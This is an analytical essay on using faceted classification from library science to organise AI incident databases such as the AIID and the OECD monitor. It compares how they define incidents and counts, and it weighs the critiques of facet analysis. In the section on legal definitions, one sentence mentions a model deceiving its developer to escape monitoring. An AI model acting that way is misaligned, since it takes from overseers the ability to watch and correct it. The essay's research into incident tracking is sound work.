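# Faceted Classification for AI Incident and Failure Databases

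## What AI incident databases record, and what a faceted scheme would change

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A typical record might describe a self-driving car that struck a pedestrian, or a fraud in which the caller used a cloned voice. Researchers, regulators and companies consult the records to see which failures recur. They need categories to do this, but many of the existing lists mix technologies, harms and the acts that led to those harms.

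Facet analysis, a method from library science, describes items along separate dimensions called facets, such as harm type or deployment sector. Each facet has a set of values, all of one kind. An indexer chooses a value from each facet that applies, instead of assigning the whole item to a single predefined class. Glushko (2020), in the textbook chapter *Faceted Classification*, credits the first working faceted scheme to S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician and librarian who proposed five universal facets in 1933. Applying the method to AI incidents raises the questions of whether it makes records easier to count, compare and search, and which dimensions should have their own facets.

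### Four databases and how they make a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Its *Contact and Follow* page now lists the Responsible AI Collaborative as its steward. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024. By September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed numbers up to incident 1697 and report 7977. These may slightly overstate the totals, since editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

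*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how human editors sort reports at the AIID. Someone submits a report, which is a source document such as a news article or a court filing. An editor searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, attaches the report to it. Otherwise, the editor checks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event that meets these criteria gets an incident ID with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also fills in four fields: alleged developer, alleged deployer, harmed or nearly harmed parties, and implicated systems. Outside groups separately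 provide codes for cause and type of harm through taxonomies they contribute.

Language models do most of the selecting and coding of incidents at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the pipeline behind the monitor (AIM), which an OECD expert group develops. The pipeline starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and the event takes the majority class. For example, an event first classed as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classed as hazards. Another model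 writes the event's title and summary and assigns its codes, using three articles from high-ranking outlets. Finally, the pipeline finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The methodology gives two figures for the daily yield, about 10 and about 30. The live list in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* supports the higher figure. It grew from about 18,912 entries around 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December, or roughly 30 a day.

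The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers more than harm. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, and grew into an independent public-interest resource. People can use its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, to submit cases of demonstrable harm or cases where a system's opacity contributed to a public backlash. Reviewers check each submission against a user guide. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes an older count of "1,000+" entries from the repository's own page. Users can filter the entries by location, industry, technology and other fields.

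The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its raw reports, which cover 1,600 incidents, from the AIID. It processes them with a language-model pipeline run by the company Arcola AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The models classify each incident on five taxonomies, which cover harm severity, legal risk level, cause, risk domain and subdomain. They must choose one of seven domains, even when an incident touches two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests giving every domain a relevance score instead. Because the tracker uses the AIID's incidents, a trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed.

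### Incident, hazard and near miss

These databases define "incident" differently. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. A hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and its editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

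Near harm is the AIID's term for what people in aviation and medicine call a near miss, an event that was on course to do harm until something stopped it. Atherton and McGregor add that whatever stopped it must be outside the system. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not, because the system's own safeguard worked. Dangers that have produced no qualifying event are "issues", a second tier that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after a backlog of such reports built up in the review queue.

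AIAAIC's definition takes in events that potentially cause harm as well as those that do, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 workshop paper that compares definitions across databases and laws. Side by side, the terms line up poorly:

| What happened | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | Incident | Incident | Incident |
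| Outside intervention stopped the harm | Incident (near harm) | No separate term; a hazard on a strict reading | Incident, if the event became public |
| Harm is plausible, but no event has taken place | Issue, or out of scope | Hazard | Outside the definition of an incident; may enter as a controversy |

The middle row is hard to apply consistently. On 5 December 2026 the OECD monitor listed a romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan, in which a fraudster used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man for money. Bank staff and police recognised the images as fakes and stepped in before he lost anything. The monitor's model labelled this an incident, although its explanation described the harm as "narrowly averted". A month earlier the monitor had listed the case of a Sydney teenager who used ChatGPT to plan a terror attack. The model labelled that case a "hazard", with the explanation that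 no attack took place.

The AIID guide uses almost the same scam, with a cloned voice and an alert bank employee, as a clear example of near harm. Both databases would therefore file the Taiwanese case under "incident", but for different reasons, and a later analyst could not tell from the label whether the man kept his savings. The AIID's field for affected parties does not help, because it groups people who were harmed with people who were nearly harmed. A separate facet for whether the harm occurred would make the distinction clear.

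Laws use still other definitions of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers certain cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if no one has been hurt.

The bottom row of the table has the largest effect on totals. The OECD's list for early December classifies a speech by the head of Britain's MI6 and an investor's warning of human extinction as hazards. By default, the AIID's editors exclude forecasts that aren't tied to an event. The gap between the OECD's roughly 19,700 entries and the AIID's 1,700 therefore reflects different inclusion rules as well as different amounts of effort spent finding entries.

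### What receives the code

The unit of classification is what a coder assigns a category to, which may be a report, an incident, a single harm or a single failure. The choice of unit changes the counts. The AIID has about 4.7 reports for every incident, so a count by report would largely measure press attention. If an automated car injures a cyclist and wrecks a parked van, that is one incident but two harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each incident separately on 13 types of harm, and warns that counts therefore overlap across categories.

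It is not always clear what counts as one incident. Some systems cause the same harm repeatedly, and McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced the term "variant" for a distinct event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. The current guide also allows separate records for a whole disinformation campaign and for one episode within it, and the same report may support both. This makes sense for someone looking up the episode, but it means that anyone adding up incidents counts that part of the campaign twice. Sidhu and colleagues include among their open problems when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeat occurrences count as one incident or many.

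Automated collection can also produce duplicate records. The OECD's pipeline gathers articles for four days after an event, and according to its methodology, later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Duplicates also occur within a single day. For 4 December 2026, the monitor lists two hazards about the same fall of Bitcoin below $50,000, which both records attribute to fears that AI will break cryptography. One has the harm type "Economic/Property" and the other has no harm type.

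### One list or several facets

An enumerative scheme lists every class in advance. Glushko contrasts it with a faceted scheme using the example of a shirt shop. A physical shop can put each shirt in only one place, so it sorts by style, then colour, then size, and a customer who wants anything white must look through every style. An online shop can describe each shirt by style, colour and size independently, so the customer can start with any of them or use only one.

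A flat list of incident categories might include "deepfake", "fraud", "chatbot" and "privacy violation". If a criminal sets up a chatbot that poses as a bank's help desk and talks a customer into transferring her savings, the case belongs under both "chatbot" and "fraud". If the coder must pick one, people who look under the other will miss the case, and if the coder may pick both, the totals count one scam twice. Tighter definitions would not help, because neither category is vague. A chatbot is a technology, fraud is an act, and the case involves both. Librarians call this overlap cross-classification, and it arises whenever someone divides one list by two or more characteristics at once.

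A faceted scheme would classify the scam as "chatbot" under technology, "fraud" under act, and "financial loss", which the flat list lacked, under harm type. "Deepfake" moves to the technology facet and "privacy violation" to harm type. If the chatbot also harvested the customer's personal data, the record needs two values under harm type because she suffered two harms. This overlap no longer comes from mixing technologies with harms in one list, but the scheme still needs a rule for handling it.

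A faceted scheme also needs fewer terms than an enumerative list. Three facets of ten values each need only 30 terms to express 1,000 combinations, each of which would need its own entry in an enumerative list. Glushko recounts that the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet had already seen this, with five categories of ten terms each that yielded 100,000 combinations.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into a flat list of 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Synthetic media is a technology, child safety concerns a group of victims, and a cyberattack is an act. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl fits at least three themes, namely synthetic media, child safety and privacy. The themes may work well enough for tracking waves of press coverage, which is the paper's purpose, but readers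 cannot tell from the totals how many incidents harmed children.

The underlying records are better organized. The OECD's monitor has separate fields for industry, affected stakeholders, harm type and the AI system's task, and the AIID separates developer from deployer. A faceted scheme could therefore build on existing fields. It would change the lists within those fields, which may still mix principles of division, and how the fields are combined, for which library science has fairly detailed rules.

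### What "analyzable" means

*AI Incident Collection*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes a trade-off between simple, structured information, which is easier to analyse, and context and detail, which help people understand what happened. Facets provide the structured information, but a database still needs free-text descriptions for the context and detail.

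For the purpose of judging a scheme, incident data are analyzable if an analyst can do four things with them. The first is to count the values in a facet without hidden double counting. A record can have several values if the analyst knows about them and can still recover the number of incidents. The two Bitcoin entries fail because an analyst can't tell from either record that the other exists. The second is to cross-tabulate facets, such as harm type against sector, which requires both codes on the same set of incidents.

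Comparing incidents over time and between databases is harder because it requires stable values, matching definitions, and dates that record what they appear to record. Atherton (2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, many of them for older events that editors had only just processed. A chart by ID number would make this burst of editing look like a burst of incidents. No set of categories can correct that, or the skew in what the press reports.

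The last requirement is search. According to the AIID's guide, editors should pair each specific name with a reusable class. A record tagged "Waymo LLC", for example, also carries "Automated driving system developers", so someone can find every case involving such developers without knowing the companies' names.

### Exclusive, exhaustive and still informative

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive "without becoming too coarse to be informative". Categories are mutually exclusive if no incident fits two of them, and collectively exhaustive if every incident fits one. An "other" category makes any list exhaustive, and a list of two very broad classes has few overlaps, but a regulator learns little from either. Adding detail to a single list brings the overlaps back.

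In principle, facets could avoid the dilemma because values need to be mutually exclusive only within a facet, each facet can stay short, and the detail comes from combining them. Whether this works depends on two assumptions: that people can agree on the value within each facet, and that one incident seldom needs several values in the same facet. The paper also points out that categories based on technology age quickly, which facets do not prevent. A set from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

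The AI Incident Database (AIID) has never tried to settle on one scheme. When it launched its first taxonomy, from CSET, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth", because reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. Its *List of taxonomies* now has three entries: CSET's, which covers harms; Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers technical causes; and the MIT AI Risk Repository's, which covers causes and risk domains. Contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies.

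Sidhu and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that the taxonomies answer different questions, which is close to the reasoning behind facets. But facets are most useful when every record has a value for each one, and they also note that none of the hosted taxonomies covers the full database. In 2021, CSET's students had coded every incident, but the collection then grew faster than the coding. An analyst who wants to compare technical cause with type of harm can use only the incidents that both groups coded.

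Since May 2025, the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) has required new taxonomies to meet seven criteria: relevance, scientific rigour, practical applicability, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and interoperability. Definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes, there should be neither too many categories to manage nor too few to be useful, and each category needs a unique identifier. The policy also gives preference to taxonomies whose makers have already applied them to all the relevant incidents and intend to continue. It does not require that a list follow a single principle of division or that its categories be mutually exclusive, so a taxonomy with "chatbot" and "fraud" side by side could meet all seven criteria.

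## The rules of facet analysis and the objections to them

Under the AIID's policy, contributors may divide a list in any way they like. Librarians have stricter rules, which they developed over several decades to keep books on the same subject together on the shelf. An incident database has no shelves, so some of these rules are obsolete there. The rules about what may go into a single list still apply in full, and the rules about order matter wherever someone has to reduce a record to one heading or code.

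### From five categories to thirteen

Meccano, a construction toy that Ranganathan saw in a London shop in 1924, partly inspired his Colon Classification of 1933, according to *Facet analysis* by the Danish information scientist Birger Hjørland. Ranganathan held that nobody can list future subjects, so a classifier should keep a stock of parts and build each class when a book needs it. He sorted the parts into five categories: personality (the main thing a subject is about), matter (its material or properties), energy (an action or process), space and time. For a book on the repair of wooden fishing boats in Kerala in the 1950s, "fishing boats" is the personality, "wood" the matter and "repair" the energy.

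The five categories fit an AI incident less well. Suppose a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot. Space and time are easy to assign, and "running over" is presumably energy. But the personality could equally be the robot or the pedestrian, and it is unclear where the broken foot belongs. Foskett, in *The Construction of a Faceted Classification for a Special Subject*, described similar trouble with a scheme he built in the 1950s for literature on occupational safety. Ranganathan ranked his categories from most to least concrete, and Foskett asked in what sense frostbite is less concrete than static electricity.

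Foskett belonged to the Classification Research Group (CRG), a London circle that kept Ranganathan's method and expanded his list of categories. Brian Vickery, another member, proposed thirteen categories in 1960. The Group's standard sequence for combining terms also has thirteen parts. Will's *Rigorous facet analysis as the basis for constructing knowledge organization systems (KOS)* lists them as thing, kind, part, property, material, process, operation, patient, product, by-product, agent, space and time. In this sequence, the robot is the thing, its faulty sensor a part, delivery the operation, the pedestrian the patient and the company that runs the robot the agent. The injury fits best under "by-product", which is an odd place for it because the injury is what makes the event an incident.

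The list therefore works better as a set of prompts than as a ready-made scheme, and its makers treated it that way. The CRG's ideas shaped the second edition of the Bliss Bibliographic Classification, a general library scheme. Its editors added a category called "relation" when they reached mathematics, a change that *Bliss Bibliographic Classification second edition (BC2)*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), dates to 1993.

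Foskett based his safety scheme on the kinds of term that recurred in titles in an abstracts journal, rather than starting from fixed categories. "The guarding of machines used by blind workers", for instance, contains a preventive measure, a source of hazard and a special class of worker. From titles like this he derived six facets: special classes of workers, industries, sources of hazards, accidents and diseases, prevention, and organisation and administration. His scheme is a close precedent for an AI incident scheme, since both describe who was at risk, where, from what and with what result.

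Jack Mills, the chief editor of the revised Bliss scheme, set out six steps for designing a faceted classification. They match the six components that ISKO lists for the scheme itself:

1. Sort the vocabulary of the field into broad facets.
2. Divide each facet into arrays, which are sub-lists such as "persons by age" and "persons by religion".
3. Choose a citation order, the sequence in which to combine terms from different facets.
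4. Choose a filing order for the classes that result.
5. Assign a notation that keeps the classes in that order.
6. Make an alphabetical index.

Mills derived the first two steps from the rules of logical division and called the third and fourth "extralogical", meaning logic alone does not settle them. An incident database can replace shelf notation with record numbers and most of the index with a search box, but it still needs the first two steps and, more often than one might expect, the third.

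### What may go into one list

Ranganathan's rules are hard to use. Michèle Hudon's survey of how librarians define facets cites a count of seven normative principles, 42 canons, 13 postulates, 22 further principles and nine devices. Spiteri's *A simplified model for facet analysis* (1998) compared these with the CRG's rules and proposed a clearer set. Vickery had already summarized the core in 1960, when he called for "homogeneous, mutually exclusive facets, each derived from single characteristic of division".

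"Homogeneous" means that all the values are things of the same kind. Will tests this by asking whether each term is a kind of the term above it. Onions are not a kind of cooking, so "onions" cannot go under "cooking", however often the two occur together. Likewise, "deepfake" cannot go under "harm", because a deepfake is not a kind of harm, even if it causes harm.

A list can be homogeneous and still break the rule of a single characteristic of division. Suppose a facet for harmed people has the values "children", "older people", "patients" and "job applicants". All of them are people, but the first two values divide people by age and the others by their situation when the harm occurred. A nine-year-old in hospital is both a child and a patient. The rule requires two lists, one for age and one for situation, and the nine-year-old then takes one value from each.

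Foskett broke this rule himself. His published schedule puts special classes of workers and industries into one facet, so a blind man who works in a coal mine fits it twice. He combined them because most workers belong to no special class, and he did not want to use index space to label them normal. An empty field takes up almost no space in a database, so the compromise is no longer worth making. Another of his facets lists deaths, accidents and injuries together, although a fatal fall is all three.

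ISKO says that mutual exclusivity is "frequently misunderstood". Nobody is both a child and middle-aged, so those two values exclude each other. But a book about music lessons for children and adolescents needs two values, even if the list is well made. Martin Frické, an information scientist at the University of Arizona, illustrates this in his 2011 article *Faceted Classification* with a chapter of Pliny's *Natural History* that covers lynxes, the unicorn and the basilisk. The chapter is about all of these, although no animal is more than one of them.

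An incident can include several harms, just as Pliny's chapter covers several animals. In the case of the automated car that injured a cyclist and wrecked a van, the values are mutually exclusive if each harm is coded separately. They are not if the incident is coded as a whole, because more than one value applies. Designers who notice this often start redefining the values, although the problem is the unit of classification.

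Another remedy is to add values for the mixed cases. *Facet-like Structures in Computer Science* (Priss, 2008) gives the example of books that span several centuries, which a scheme could label "17th–19th century" or simply "multi-century". This works if mixed cases are few and follow a pattern, as adjacent centuries do. Harms can occur in any combination, so eight types would need 255 values. A single value for "multiple harms" would keep the list short but hide which harms occurred. It is better to code each harm, or to let an incident have several values and report the number of incidents beside the number of codes.

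Frické doubts that values within a facet have to exclude each other. He finds the usual arguments for this rule inconclusive and would allow richer combinations inside a facet. That seems right for describing what a book is about. Statistics provide a stronger reason for the rule, because the counts for each value add up to the number of items only when the values are exclusive.

Designers usually add "other" and "unknown" to make the values exhaustive as well, and a database should keep the two separate. "Other" means that the coder knows what the harm was but the list has no value for it, while "unknown" means that the reports do not give enough information to identify the harm. If "other" grows, the list needs revision, but revising the list will not reduce "unknown", which grows when the sources have too little detail.

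### How far combination goes

Six facets of eight values each need 48 terms and can express 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations. Adding one value to one facet adds 32,768 combinations, and no existing record has to change. Foskett saw an unforeseen combination become useful in a scheme for the packaging industry. The scheme listed "paper" under materials and "drawing" (stretching a sheet into shape) under operations, at a time when manufacturers drew only metal containers. When drawn paperboard containers appeared a few years later, the scheme could already classify them by combining the two terms.

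Although such a scheme can describe 262,144 combinations, the AIID's roughly 1,700 incidents would fill fewer than one in a hundred of them even if no two were alike. An analyst who crosses two facets gets 64 cells with an average of about 27 incidents each, which is enough for some comparisons. With three facets, the average falls to about three. Facets let analysts ask very specific questions, but most of the answers will rest on a few cases or none.

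The arithmetic also assumes that any value in one facet can go with any value in another. Librarians call such facets orthogonal. Foskett found that some facets are not orthogonal, because a food company performs different operations on cereals than on fish. He saw two solutions. One is a single list of operations, worded abstractly enough to fit every product, which makes it easy to record an operation that spreads from one industry to another. The other is a separate list for each product, which uses names that people in the trade recognise. Classifying the failures of AI systems involves the same choice. "Missed a pedestrian" makes sense for a car and "invented a court case" for a chatbot. "Failed to detect something present" and "reported something that does not exist" are clumsier, but they let an analyst compare the two systems with others.

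In a precoordinated scheme, someone combines terms in advance, either when making the scheme or when indexing the item. In a postcoordinated scheme, the indexer records the terms separately and the searcher combines them. (In medical coding, "postcoordination" also covers a clinician combining codes while recording a case.) The Bliss editors made many compounds in advance, including "arthritis", which combines inflammation with joints. They did this because people look for "arthritis" and may not think to look for its parts. Incident databases have similar compounds, such as "sextortion" or "robocall scam", and can offer them as search terms that each stand for a combination of values.

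Will points out a weakness of postcoordination, which is that the separate terms do not show how they relate to each other. Suppose the record of the cyclist and the van has the harm types "injury" and "property damage" and the severities "severe" and "minor". A search for severe property damage will find it, even though the injury was severe and the property damage was minor. The search works only if each harm has its own row, with its own type and severity.

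### What a thing is and what it does

Will's most useful contribution is to distinguish facets from roles. He adopts the definition in the international standard for thesauri, which makes a facet a group of concepts "of the same inherent category", such as people, materials or activities. A thing's facet therefore depends on what it is, while its role is the part it plays in a particular case. A child belongs to the people facet whether they are the agent who steams a cabbage or the patient whom a doctor treats. Will concludes that the CRG's sequence of thirteen is a sequence of roles, since "agent" and "patient" can both come from the people facet. Hudon traces the confusion to Ranganathan, who assigned terms to his categories by their nature and then gave each category a function in the finished class number.

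AI incident records need the distinction because the same organisation turns up in different positions. A bank might appear in three cases:

| What happened | What the organisation is | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own credit model turns down applicants because of where they live | Bank | Developer and deployer |
| A chatbot that the bank licensed from a supplier misstates loan terms | Bank | Deployer |
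| A caller with a cloned voice persuades the bank to release money | Bank | Harmed party |

A single list of "actors" with values such as "bank", "developer" and "victim" mixes organisation types with roles, so each case would fit at least two values. If the database has only a list of roles, nobody can find all the cases that involve banks. If it has only a list of organisation types, a search for banks mixes those that caused harm with those that suffered it. The solution is to use the same list of entity types for each role. The AIID's separate fields for developer, deployer and harmed parties already come close to this.

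The bank both built its credit model and used it, so roles are not mutually exclusive when the unit being classified is an organisation in a case. Classifying each link between an organisation and an incident instead makes the roles mutually exclusive, because the bank then has one link as developer and another as deployer.

Roles matter most when both sides are of the same kind. If a fifteen-year-old makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate, "minor" describes both the perpetrator and the victim. If records have only the tag "minor", a count of child victims would correctly include this case, but it would also wrongly include a case in which a fifteen-year-old defrauded a pensioner.

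Will's definition of a facet is stricter than common usage. Online shops treat price and colour as facets, but he regards them as arrays within a single facet of objects. The type and severity of a harm would likewise be two arrays within his facet of harms. Whether a list is called a facet or an array matters little, as long as it has a single characteristic of division.

### Citation order

A shelf, a printed list and a folder tree all force a choice about which facet comes first. Three incidents are enough to show the effect:

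- A: a hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose and a patient is injured.
- B: a caller with a cloned voice gets a hospital clerk to pay a false invoice.
- C: an airline's chatbot promises a refund that the airline then refuses to pay.

The indexer codes each incident by sector, harm and technology, writes the three values as a string in a fixed order, and then sorts the strings alphabetically.

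| Sector, then harm, then technology | Harm, then sector, then technology |
|---|---|
| Health – financial loss – voice cloning (B) | Financial loss – health – voice cloning (B) |
| Health – physical injury – chatbot (A) | Financial loss – transport – chatbot (C) |
| Transport – financial loss – chatbot (C) | Physical injury – health – chatbot (A) |

Only the leading facet keeps all its related cases together. Putting sector first groups the two hospital cases but separates the financial losses, putting harm first does the reverse, and putting technology first would group the two chatbots. Foskett's safety scheme puts the source of the hazard before the means of prevention, so material on machine guards is spread over presses, winches and hoisting tackle. To keep the guards together, he would have had to scatter the material on each machine.

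Six facets can be arranged in 720 orders, and librarians have proposed several principles for choosing one. Ranganathan ordered facets from concrete to abstract. Mills put what the field exists to produce first, followed by the means of producing it. Foskett asked at each step how readers would most want the literature grouped, so he put special classes of workers ahead of industries, because the field is concerned with the health of the worker and "not of the industry". He also noticed that all these principles gave much the same order, and suspected that people had chosen the order by instinct and used the principles to justify it.

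People are likely to disagree about which facet should come first for AI incidents. The harmed party would come first by Foskett's reasoning, but an engineer would start with the system and a hospital regulator with the sector. Mills accepted that the choice of order is somewhat arbitrary and required only that nobody could show another order to be better.

Early tests suggest that a single fixed order makes retrieval worse. In the first Cranfield experiments, which compared indexing systems, the faceted scheme performed worse than the others. Its success rate rose to 83% when the testers entered each topic at several places in the file. According to Hjørland, Vickery concluded from this that faceted schemes retrieve as well as other systems. The improvement also suggests that much of the scheme's poor performance came from giving each document only one place.

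### What remains of the order in a database

Computers remove most of that difficulty. Priss argues that facets are fully useful only in computer interfaces, where nobody has to fix their order or list their combinations. Frické (2017), in *Faceted Classification, Analysis and Search*, adds that filters give the same result in any order. For example, filtering for chatbots and then for financial loss finds the same records as applying those filters in reverse.

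Frické (2011) explains that sorting a table by one column and then by another in effect chooses a citation order. The order is easy to change, but someone has to choose one for the page that visitors see first. If that page groups incidents by technology, a casual reader will get an impression of which technologies cause trouble but may never see which groups of people are harmed.

The order also matters when a record is exported. A regulator's form or a spreadsheet may have room for only one code per incident, so whoever writes the export has to choose which facet to keep. The same problem arises within a facet when incidents are counted. A pie chart of incidents by harm type needs one "main" harm for each incident, so the crash that injured a cyclist and wrecked a van needs a rule of precedence. If injury outranks property damage, the chart will understate property damage, and will do so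 more when the incidents are more serious. ISKO says that library theory has no general principle for ranking the arrays within a facet and calls the matter largely pragmatic. Whoever publishes the chart should therefore include the rule with it.

The order of the questions also matters. Coders should record whether actual harm occurred before recording its type, because a case without actual harm has no type to record. A coder who has just classed a case as "fraud" may also be quicker to see financial loss in it than one who considered the harm first. A designer can test for this by giving two groups of coders the same cases with the questions in different orders.

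### Are facets only database fields?

The library theory may seem unnecessary if a computer stores each facet in a column and filters by it. Priss reports that computer scientists new to the idea sometimes say facets are just fields in a relational database, and she finds some truth in this. Frické partly supports this view when he describes a basic faceted record as a set of key-value pairs, such as "gender: male, age: old", which would fit in a row of a table.

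Priss considers fields more general than facets. A facet usually has a full list of permitted values, often arranged in a hierarchy so that a search for "fiction" also finds drama and crime novels. A field needs neither the list nor the hierarchy. For example, an incident's title and ID number are fields but not facets. Will similarly objects to catalogues that use "facet" for any piece of information about a document, including its size and copyright status.

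The objection is right that a faceted scheme needs no special software and can be stored in a plain table. But a table can also have a "category" column containing "chatbot", "fraud" and "privacy violation", and the database will report no error. Software can check that a value is on the list but not that the list has a single characteristic of division, which is what the library rules address.

Frické's basic model, which he calls "ersatz" faceting, works only if every facet could apply to every item. The same limit applies to fields. Amazon, for example, sells laptops and rents out computing as a service. "Available for pickup near you" makes sense for a laptop but not for a service, so no single set of facets covers both. A monitor that lists both crashes and speeches about future danger has the same problem. A speech has no deployer or injured party, and if coders leave those fields blank,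 an analyst may read the blanks as missing data. Such a database needs to record the type of each entry first, then apply a set of facets that suits that type.

### The objection that the method has no empirical basis

Hjørland objects to how facet analysis chooses its facets, which neither the database nor the rules for values determine. He holds that facet analysis is a form of rationalism because it derives categories by reasoning about concepts and has no developed procedure for learning from the things it classifies. He starts by distinguishing logical division, which splits a class, from classification in the sciences, which mostly groups individual things by the properties they share.

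He draws on John Stuart Mill's contrast between artificial and natural classification. Linnaeus grouped plants by the number of their stamens and pistils. Mill objected that plants with the same number seldom have much else in common, so the groups are of little use for thinking about plants. In a natural classification, members of a group share many important properties, so we can infer a good deal about a member from its group. The periodic table is a strong example, because chemists used it to predict undiscovered elements and some of their properties.

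An AI incident scheme could easily fail Mill's test. For example, a facet for the day of the week on which an incident happened would satisfy every formal rule. Its seven values are of the same kind, follow a single characteristic of division, and have no overlaps or gaps, and coders would rarely disagree about them. But a regulator would probably learn nothing from this facet about why AI systems fail.

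Hjørland and Bragato Barros (2024), in *Domain Analysis Versus Facet Analysis*, apply the criticism to Mills's treatment of medicine. Mills defined medicine as the technology of maintaining people's health and treating their sickness, and from this he derived facets for kinds of person, parts of the body, processes such as disease, operations such as surgery, and agents such as doctors and hospitals. Hjørland and Bragato Barros object that these facets were not based on any study of medical practice or literature, and suspect that they reflect a biomedical view of illness that leaves out the patient's social circumstances. They also cite the draft zoology section of the Bliss scheme. Its compilers relied mainly on a single book from the 1960s because it covered all living animals, but zoologists have since rejected many of the book's groupings.

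Applied to the OECD's definition of an AI incident, Mills's procedure yields facets for the system, the point at which things went wrong (development, use or malfunction) and the harm. It does not yield a facet for whether someone stopped the harm in time, because the definition covers only harm that happened. Hjørland's criticism is correct on this point, since the need for that facet became clear from a case, the romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff interrupted.

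Mills (2004) defends facet analysis in *Faceted Classification and Logical Division in Information Retrieval*, where he calls faceted classification "the only viable form" for making the location of information optimally predictable. He also argues that Jason Farradane, a CRG member who worked upwards from individual terms, arrived at remarkably similar classifications. If so, it would matter little whether one worked from the top down or from the bottom up. But Hjørland looked for evidence of the similarity and found none, and the Cranfield results do not support the claim that only faceted classification is viable.

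Frické distinguishes relations between classes that science has to discover from those that follow by logic. Zoologists have to find out that horses are animals, but anyone can work out that a young man is a man. Similarly, a fatal injury is an injury by definition, but only data can show whether voice-cloning fraud falls mostly on older people. This distinction explains well how the values in a scheme relate to each other, and it allows a scheme to use logic without relying on it for facts, but it doesn't settle how to choose the facets.

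The most effective reply to Hjørland is how the people he criticises worked. Vickery wrote in 1959 that nobody can group the terms of a new field a priori, and that one must first examine its literature. Librarians call this literary warrant, and Foskett followed it when he took his facets from titles in a safety journal. Thomas Dousa and Fidelia Ibekwe-SanJuan concluded in 2014 that Vickery's method mixes rationalist elements with empirical and practical ones, as most classification schemes do.

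Hjørland (2014) argues in *Is Facet Analysis Based on Rationalism?* that reading the literature is not an empirical method unless the classifier reports which observations were made, how the sample was chosen and how the design follows from it. Foskett, for example, prints six titles and recommends "a wide range of the literature", but does not say how many titles he read or what he did with those that fitted no facet. This is a fault of documentation, however, and a designer can correct it by publishing the sample and listing the titles that did not fit.

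Hjørland's preferred alternative, domain analysis, asks classifiers to study the competing theories in a field and to be open about which one they follow. A peer reviewer of the 2024 article pointed out that domain analysis does not show how to turn the results into a scheme. Hjørland and Bragato Barros accept that facet analysis is the more concrete "how to do it" method. In the 2014 article, Hjørland also grants that nobody can organise observations without some categories to put them in. The two approaches therefore do different jobs, and an incident scheme can take its facets and values from a documented sample of records, then use the logical rules to remove overlaps.

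The choice of sample can also bias the facets. Hjørland and Bragato Barros warn that word patterns in a literature reflect whatever outlook dominates it. Most AI incident records start from news reports, so facets built on them will be detailed where journalists are interested and vague elsewhere. Journalists report a car crash the day it happens but may never report a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a small amount, and a designer who reads only the news might not think of a value for that kind of failure. Adding court filings, complaints to regulators and companies' internal reports to the sample would correct some of this bias.

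Analysts can run Mill's test once coders have applied a facet to enough records. The more the types of harm differ from one sector to another, the more an analyst can infer about the harm from the sector. If the types are much the same everywhere, the sector facet explains little, but that is not a reason to delete it, because a hospital regulator still has to find the hospital cases.

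## What medical vocabularies and ontologies show about combining and revising terms

Biologists and hospital coders combine terms from separate lists every day in databases with millions of entries, and researchers have measured how well they do it. Their vocabularies have also remained in use through decades of revision, which no AI incident scheme has yet had to do.

### The three aspects of the Gene Ontology

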